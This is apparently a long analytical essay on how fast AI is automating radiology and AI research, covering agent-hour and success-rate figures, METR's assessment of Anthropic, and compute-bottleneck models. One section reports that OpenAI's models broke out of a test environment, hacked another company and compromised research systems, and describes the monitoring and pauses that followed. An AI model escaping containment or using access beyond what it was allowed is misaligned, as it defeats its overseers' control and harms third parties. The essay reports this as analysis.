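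The first of Muff's difficulties is about accuracy, because regulators wanted assurance about how well the software would work in future, which no test on past images can fully give. Monitoring also partly addresses insurers' fear that one error will be repeated thousands of times, because a program that reads millions of scans produces enough data to reveal a fault that would go unnoticed in one radiologist. But some missed cancers are not discovered for a year or more, and by then the software may have cleared many more women.

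The best-known study of Vara's software, PRAIM, covered about 460,000 women at 12 German screening centres, but it provides only limited evidence for Vara's new mode because, as Constantin points out, it tested a different way of using the software. A radiologist read every mammogram in both PRAIM and MASAI.

Muff does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reading "tomorrow". VI Partners' copy of Vara's announcement, *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening*, says that any rollout will follow national guidelines and each country's clinical readiness. Approval of the device has therefore removed one legal barrier but left others. Guideline writers may be waiting for a trial in which no radiologist sees the low-risk mammograms. Such a trial was hard to justify before any software was approved to work that way.

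### Patients' safety or doctors' jobs

The rules have a reasonable medical purpose. Programs can lose accuracy at new hospitals, and computer-aided mammography fell short of expectations even when radiologists checked its results. Without those radiologists, nobody could have overruled the software. Requiring a doctor to read each scan is a crude safeguard, but it is easy to enforce, and it makes clear whom a patient can sue.

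The same requirement also protects doctors' incomes, so doctors' organisations have an interest in keeping it. It applies whether the software is bad or outperforms most radiologists, and whether or not the doctor who signs the report adds anything. Where radiologists are scarce, it makes patients wait longer. If an autonomous tool missed slightly fewer cancers than the available radiologists, the rule would harm the patients it was meant to protect.

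One way to tell the two purposes apart is to see whether the rules change in response to evidence. They did for IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised and Medicare found a way to pay for. However, eye specialists had less to lose than radiologists would, because the software mostly sends them patients from clinics that had no specialist. The hospital signature rule has no similar way for software to earn an exemption through good results. It probably began as an ordinary way to hold doctors accountable when no one else could have read a scan, and later came to protect their jobs without anyone changing it.

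### Whether the law causes the delay

Legal documents show what hospitals may not do, but a ban delays automation only if hospitals would otherwise have replaced their radiologists. For example, the United States has no autonomous radiology tools, and the public record doesn't show why. The FDA publishes the devices it clears but generally doesn't disclose failed applications. Companies may have applied and failed to meet the standard, never applied because their software was not good enough, or decided that an approved product would not sell while insurers refused to cover it. In the first two cases the main cause would be accuracy, and in the third it would be insurance.

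Katz's remarks are some evidence that the law matters, because Katz could act if the rules changed. But it is much easier to say on a panel that a hospital would replace radiologists than to replace them and take responsibility for the first missed cancer.

Comparing countries over the next few years should be more informative. If European programmes stop reading normal mammograms soon after their guidelines allow it, while American hospitals with equally good software do not, American law will look like the main cause of the delay. If European radiologists keep reading nearly all of them anyway, the cause is more likely to be doubts about accuracy or the difficulty of reorganising the work.

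## Measurements inside AI companies: how much of a researcher's job AI now does

To measure how much of an AI researcher's job machines do, someone first has to list the job's tasks. The O\*NET database is little help. Its closest entry, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks, and the first, analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

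### A task list for AI research

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposes a more detailed list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It divides the research work of a leading AI company into over sixty tasks in six groups.

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put people and computing power |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans |
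| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, behaviour of models, other people's work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress and decisions |

Each group has subgroups. Those in "Run", for example, include watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service that answers users' requests reliable.

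Epoch AI's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1, it is an occasional convenience. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result, and at 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

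An average of these ratings could mislead readers about jobs. Suppose every task at one company rates a 3, while at a second company, half the tasks rate a 5 and half rate a 1. Both average 3. At the first company, people still take part in every task. At the second, half the tasks need almost nobody and the rest take about as long as before. If the tasks originally took equal time, then by Amdahl's law output per researcher can roughly double at most.

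Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. Its researchers split a task whenever they thought machines would take over its parts at very different times, and they went into more detail on tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. That makes the list more useful for tracking automation, but the share of tasks automated depends partly on how the researchers divided the work. They add that AI systems may not need to do some of the tasks. A team of AIs might not need a memo summarising its findings, and future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like current research.

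### Agent hours at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the work its researchers give to coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code over many steps. OpenAI reported that in January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output.

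OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens are a poor measure of planning because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Agents could therefore influence decisions more than their share of planning tokens suggests. But OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

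The report's best-known figure is that by mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure means 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, including agents that other agents start. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug for six hours and keeps one answer, that counts as three agent-workdays but produces one bug fix. The figure could also understate what agents do, because an agent may write in a few minutes what takes a person all afternoon. The summer was an unusual time to measure this, because OpenAI had paused some training after a security incident (Fortune, 2026).

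Spending has grown even faster than running time. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that by the time OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November, the median was $2,400 and the heaviest users reached about $23,000. OpenAI presumably pays much less than its customers do and can afford to use agents on less valuable work, so this spending is weaker evidence that the agents are worth having than it would be at an ordinary company.

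Agents now do some of the work that researchers' colleagues used to do. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that were not working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to spend the time on other improvements, a shift similar to the one banks hoped for among tellers. Researchers also posted less often in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they did not take their questions to another channel staffed by people. OpenAI does not report what happened to the number of support staff.

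### More code and more experiments

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The growth coincided with wider use of agents, but OpenAI points out that it also had much more computing power, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

Counts of code are even harder to interpret. In a July note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined what it means that Anthropic researchers were producing eight times as much code. That depends on how far code can substitute for the rest of research, such as thinking of experiments and making sense of results.

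Suppose researchers used to spend half of an eight-hour day coding. If code is of little use without their other work, they will shift time to that work as coding gets faster. METR calculates that AI must then have made coding at least 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. They would code for about 1.4 hours a day and have 6.6 hours for everything else, up from four. If that other work limits progress, research might go about 65% faster, even though researchers produce eight times as much code.

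But if extra code is very valuable by itself, researchers will spend more of the day producing it. A fivefold speed-up would then be enough for an eightfold increase in output, with researchers spending 6.4 hours a day on coding and 1.6 on everything else. The same increase could therefore occur whether coding had become a small part of the job or most of it. METR would need to know how researchers spend their time to tell which had happened.

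### How often agents finish the job

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. In the November report, OpenAI estimated that when researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

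How much these percentages matter depends on how long it takes to check the results. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the person has to start from scratch if the attempt fails.

| Agent's success rate | Expected human time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 159 minutes | 12% |
| 25% | 155 minutes | 14% |
| 46% | 117 minutes | 35% |
| 79% | 58 minutes | 68% |

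In this example, doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% nearly triples the time saved. At a success rate of 11%, the agent would save no time, because checking its work would take as much time as its successes saved. But a failed attempt is often partly useful, and a researcher may see within a minute that an agent has gone wrong, so the real savings are probably larger.

The 46% covers only delegated tasks, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If researchers delegate 40% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents complete about 18% of all such tasks, and the share rises to close to 46% if researchers delegate nearly all of them. Researchers also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate and hide some of the progress.

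Longer tasks still need more supervision. According to the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months. An intervention might be a one-sentence correction or an hour of debugging, so the figure doesn't measure how much work people still did. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Excluding them is a sensible way to avoid guessing, but it probably removes many research tasks in which the hard part is deciding what counts as success.

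Based on its measurements, OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's definition of the intern covers only tasks the system can do, which a person still assigns, rather than the whole job that the word "intern" suggests. The system finished fewer than half of the half-day tasks it was given, a lower rate than an employer would normally accept from a human intern, but it is still useful because it can work all night and run in hundreds of copies.

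### Trials with people and tests without them

Experiments can measure how much faster AI makes people if researchers can find a suitable comparison group. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% (METR, February 2026 update). Participants in its later trial were probably faster with AI, but METR considered the new data very weak evidence of how much faster. It had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

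METR has since tried a design that avoids some of these problems. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone had AI, this measures the improvement from one model to the next, and the total benefit over working without AI could be much larger. The task is also easy to delegate, because timing the script shows whether an attempt has worked.

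Tests of AI working by itself have a similar limit. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes a person. In recent METR data, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that multiplying task length by the same amount does not always add the same difficulty. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. For longer tasks, difficulty rises steadily with length, which gives some support to using the measure in the range that now matters most.

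On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

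In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of METR's own work. Its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's explanation is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to recognise.

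The failed evaluation designs are the most direct evidence so far that some tasks under "design" still need people. The evidence would be stronger with a human comparison, because researchers also discard most of their own ideas. If METR's staff found one in ten of their colleagues' first proposals useful, a model could fail several times in a row without being worse than those colleagues.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

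All these measures concern tasks or inputs. Another approach is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the data covered unreleased models, though METR could not use those models freely.

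METR's published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
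| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later improvement look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do. The tests are also increasingly saturated. The best models already get most questions right, which makes a new model's improvement harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the unreleased models important to the result because someone who looked only at public ones could argue that progress had jumped once without its underlying pace changing.

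AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim concerns scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely these scores track real-world ability.

Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, forecasts, and details of what might slow research down. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.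 METR took no payment. One member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic around the time of the assessment, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the cause.

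Research also needs computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the speed-up falls below half once growth in this computing power is counted. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, because otherwise they will be waiting for results. Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

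software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling both labour and computing power doubles the pace of progress. Doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%, so less than half of the gain would have happened without the extra computing power. Whether AI caused the rest depends partly on how "caused" is defined, since Anthropic might have bought less computing power if AI had not made its researchers faster.

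The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, that AI assistance may have had little to do with Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast from late 2025. OpenAI's models had also begun improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Nobody credited coding agents for that change, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from the same technique a year later.

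This explanation fits the timing well, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It less clearly explains why the fast pace has continued, which METR attributes to AI for reasons that Anthropic redacted. If AI is the cause, Anthropic's pace should rise further as the models improve, whereas a late benefit from one technique should leave it steady at a new level.

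METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. METR also found that AI working without people cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training models. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

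### From faster progress to faster researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and the growth in computing power stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
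2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no extra computing power for experiments, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace for months takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as people alone would supply.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, saying internal models make them about 12 times as productive. The estimate depends heavily on the second step. If computing power for experiments grew as fast as labour, as Tadepalli expects, labour would need to grow only two- to threefold instead of four- to ninefold, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

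A tenfold gain would also be surprising because, by Amdahl's law, it requires that the work AI does not speed up originally took no more than a tenth of researchers' time. If deciding what to work on took 15% of the week and AI did not help with it, the gain could not exceed 6.7 times. Either AI already helps a good deal with choosing and judging research at Anthropic, or those tasks took little time, or the true gain is smaller than tenfold. OpenAI found that agents do very little high-level planning, which makes the first possibility doubtful, at least at OpenAI.

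### How many researchers the companies employ

Headcounts for tellers and radiologists go back decades, but AI research has no comparable public series. O\*NET's occupation "computer and information research scientists" includes people in many other organisations and fields. METR saw Anthropic's staffing data, but neither Bot Mutiny nor Lorica gives the number of researchers. OpenAI's September report compares agents' hours with those of its research staff but doesn't give the number of staff.

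OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its total number of researchers could therefore stay the same even if people who write experimental code were replaced by people who maintain the systems that agents run on.

The closest thing to a trend is Cotra's assumption that the human research workforce is growing at roughly its old rate. If that is right and AI has made researchers several times as productive, Anthropic has so far had enough work for all of them. But the fast period has lasted only about a year, and the number of bank tellers also grew for years before it fell. Anthropic is also growing so quickly that it might have hired more people even without AI.

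Yearly counts of researchers by role and seniority would be more informative than a total. When AT&T automated its exchanges, mostly junior work disappeared. OpenAI's agents are best at tasks that a company might otherwise give to a newcomer, such as watching a training run and fixing a broken experiment. A fall in junior hiring could therefore be the earliest sign of job losses, even while the total number of researchers was still rising.

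## Whether the same three causes would delay the automation of AI research

AI research has residual tasks, and demand for it may well grow, but almost no laws require a person to do it. Compared with a hospital, an AI company is also affected more by how many experiments its computers can run and how freely it can reorganize its work.

### Judgement as a residual task

People at AI companies still choose research directions, judge results and coordinate projects. In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) expects such work to last. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Coding agents speed up only the coding, which was perhaps a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, they could then make an engineer at most 1.5 times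 as productive.

Narayanan applies similar reasoning to research. AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check than at creative ones, and nobody has a clear test of creativity. Narayanan expects researchers to spend less time building AI systems and more time evaluating them, because each new use of AI needs its own evaluation. The work left to people would then include evaluation, which would grow as machines improve. AI models have designed evaluations for METR's staff, but the staff found none of them useful, which gives this some support.

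Software that gets better at reading scans does not get better at a radiologist's other tasks, such as performing biopsies and talking to patients. In AI research, however, choosing an experiment, interpreting the result and planning the next one all consist of reading, reasoning and writing. One general system can improve at all of these tasks together, so the number of tasks in a researcher's job may delay its full automation very little.

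Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study that compared research decisions by people and by the company's models. Models released in 2025 did better than people half the time, and in April 2026 a newer model, Mythos Preview, did better 64% of the time. The study probably leaves out decisions whose outcomes take months to appear or remain in dispute, which are the decisions companies most want experienced people to make.

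AI companies can also train models on records of their own researchers' work, including which experiments people proposed, what colleagues said about them and how the experiments turned out. Few hospitals have similar records of radiologists' conversations with other doctors. But AI companies have plentiful records only of small decisions. A company that runs thousands of minor experiments a year may decide only a few times whether to commit to a huge training run, so a model would have few examples of such decisions to learn from.

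*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how fast the work that only people can do is shrinking. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon brings about 60% of the remaining work within AI's reach. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, as it has since 2023, work that only people can do would shrink from, say, half of the total to about 4% in a year.

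The calculation assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, but length alone does not determine which research tasks AI can do. An hour-long meeting to decide whether to abandon a project may be harder to automate than a week of coding.

Better data could settle much of this. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its research work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI automates each, but has published only totals. Ratings for each task over several years would show whether people still do the work that needs judgement while AI takes over the rest. Narayanan's team is trying a more direct test, in which AI agents get a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people have already worked on but not yet published their work on. Those people then judge the agents' work.

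### Fast progress with people still in the role

Even if some tasks do stay with people, they may not slow research much. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do a share α of research tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. With unlimited AI labour, research output can rise by at most a factor of

(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how far extra work on some research tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others.

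| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | Ceiling if tasks cannot make up for each other (σ = 0) | Ceiling at Tadepalli's main estimate (σ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

With σ at zero, the ceiling is the same as in Amdahl's law. No company would get near the limits in the last column, since AI labour is never unlimited, but they show how strongly the ceiling depends on σ. If researchers can make up for a weak plan by trying many more variations of it, the tasks still done by people hold back progress far less.

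Tadepalli also asks whether progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. AI would have to take on new tasks fast enough, and its efficiency would have to improve fast enough, so that the same chips supply more AI labour. In simulations based on the range of published estimates, AI took on tasks fast enough 85% of the time, its efficiency improved fast enough 56% of the time, and both happened 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of such an acceleration. Still, in this model a shortage of AI labour is a more likely obstacle than the tasks AI cannot do.

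Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and reach a less favourable result. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. The company's models had improved by 16 points, so the gain was only about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. A gain of 15% a point would have made staff about nine times as productive. Staff have since informally reported a 12-fold gain, but with stronger models, so that figure is not directly comparable. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate very rough and expect the gain per point to keep rising.

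### Experiments and computing power

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. A company with a million AI researchers and no spare chips could think of many ideas but test few of them. How much this matters depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments (the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power).

The table uses the standard formula for combining two inputs, gives them equal weight and keeps computing power fixed.

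| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the labour | Research output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 times | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports that, at an elasticity of 0.83, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. So even with an elasticity that implies a firm limit, progress could accelerate greatly before reaching that limit.

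The best-known attempt to measure the elasticity produced two opposite estimates. For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and labor are probably good substitutes. On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58.

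The second model counts experiments instead of raw computing power, and assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's best AI model. Those AI models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even as chips got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments, whereas the first model's estimate implies that computing power would not cap the gains from AI labour.

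The data don't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of training computing power at every company in every year. This in effect holds the number of large experiments constant, even though that number is one of the second model's inputs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. They call the earlier findings inconclusive.

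The choice between the two models depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large AI models. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that methods for the main stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that is right, AI researchers confined to small experiments would miss many of the best ideas.

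On the other hand, computing power per researcher has grown enormously over the past decade without either computing power or researchers becoming useless, which would be surprising if the elasticity of substitution between them were zero. The limit on computing power is also rising, because the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. That growth could slow, since local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

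Ho and Whitfill think the existing data is shakier than most people realise, as they write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The ideal test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives, such as varying only the amount of AI labour, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

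A shortage of computing power would slow research, but it would protect researchers' jobs only indirectly, by making AI labour more expensive compared with human labour. A chip that runs an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time, whereas people can think without chips. Companies seem to find the expense worthwhile. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though probably from a very small base. If AI became better than people at choosing experiments, a shortage would also give companies more reason to let AI choose them, because they could run only a few.

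### Liability without a licence

Almost none of the rules that keep a radiologist in the role apply to AI research. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, and no public insurer refuses to pay for an experiment that a machine designed. The company that employs the researchers also uses their results, so when an agent wastes a week of computing time, the company bears the cost and there is no patient who could sue. The company can tolerate an agent that often fails, as long as someone notices each failure before it gets expensive.

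A company may still want a person to be accountable for its largest decisions. An executive who approves a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars will probably want to question someone who understands the plan. That protects the jobs of a few senior people, and only while the executive trusts their answers more than the AI's.

State laws impose some duties on the largest developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from January 2027 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours. California has required published frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days since January 2026. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois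 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These duties concern what a company discloses and how it manages risk. Unlike New York's medical law, which reserves diagnosis for people, they do not reserve any research task for people. A company could have AI systems do all of its research and still comply, provided it published its framework, reported its incidents and, in Illinois, passed its audits. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

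The laws could still slow research indirectly. A company that has published the conditions under which it will stop training may find it embarrassing to continue once those conditions are met. Auditors may also ask who reviewed a risky experiment, and they may not accept review by another AI. It is too early to know, because the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

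A security incident slowed OpenAI's research more visibly than any of these laws has. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release.

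OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time. OpenAI had also begun monitoring far more of its training and testing, and this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

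A second set of restrictions followed on August 7, when early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Astra had to run in more secure systems, and its use of computing power fell by 59.2% over the next week. Other models' use rose by 17.2%, which OpenAI calculated made up for about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that the other models had been using about three times as much computing power as Astra, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

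The July shutdown covered systems that many projects shared, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. The August rules applied to one model, so researchers moved the chips to other models. A law or company policy that restricts only the most dangerous model may therefore redirect research more than it slows it. However, the chips were probably less useful on weaker models, and one week is a short time to judge from. If Astra would also have been OpenAI's best AI researcher, restricting it could delay automation even if every chip stayed in use.

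Neither restriction required OpenAI to keep people in research jobs. The new controls temporarily gave staff more work, such as rebuilding systems and investigating alerts, but OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. The pause is better evidence that safety problems can delay research than that liability will preserve researchers' jobs.

### Why demand protects jobs without delaying automation

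Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and AI makes each of them five times as productive. If the company then wants six times as much research, it needs 1,200 people. Headcount rises by 20% even though AI does most of the work. The growing demand saves the researchers' jobs but doesn't prevent any of their tasks from being automated.

Growing demand for AI research may even bring full automation forward, because the research produces better AI, which can then take over more of the work. In radiology, by contrast, ordering more scans does not necessarily improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Employment in AI research could therefore grow fastest in the years just before machines become able to do the whole job.

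Whether jobs grow in the meantime depends partly on labour's share of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour can't substitute for computing power at all, the number of researchers will grow as they become more productive only if the elasticity of demand for research exceeds 3. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, demand elasticity only has to exceed 1. With Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of 2.58 for the elasticity of substitution, employment would grow even if companies wanted no more research than before, because they would hire people instead of buying chips. All three results assume that AI still needs a person to work with, because otherwise a company that wants more labour can run more copies of the AI.

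Growing employment at AI companies is consistent with any of these possibilities. Tadepalli cites estimates that staff numbers at leading companies have grown by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4 a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Those counts include sales and operations staff, and investors funded much of the hiring. A better test of demand would be whether a company whose research budget had stopped growing kept hiring researchers as AI made them more productive.

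### Rebuilding research around AI

Companies often take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. Narayanan gives the example of factory owners, who gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric ones. They took about 40 years to learn to move power to wherever it was useful and arrange the factory around an assembly line. Narayanan expects AI to take decades to change most workplaces for the same reason, and thinks the reorganisation has hardly begun even in software engineering.

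AI research should be easier to reorganise than a factory or a telephone network. AT&T had to replace its customers' telephones and teach the public to dial. An AI company already has its tools, data and results in digital form, its staff write the software they work with, and it can change how it runs experiments without its customers' permission. A handful of companies do most of the leading research, so the change does not have to spread through thousands of cautious employers.

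Oks argues that mobile banking made bank branches less necessary. Similarly, companies might stop needing researchers to do some tasks before any machine can do them well. For example, judgement about which ideas to test is valuable mainly because tests are expensive. If tests become cheap, a company can try nearly everything and needs that judgement less.

Suppose one in five of a skilled researcher's ideas works, and choosing each idea takes $10,000 of the researcher's time. Suppose also that only one in 50 of an AI's ideas works, but each costs almost nothing to produce.

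| Cost of testing one idea | Cost per success, researcher's ideas | Cost per success, AI's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $55,000 | $50,000 |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
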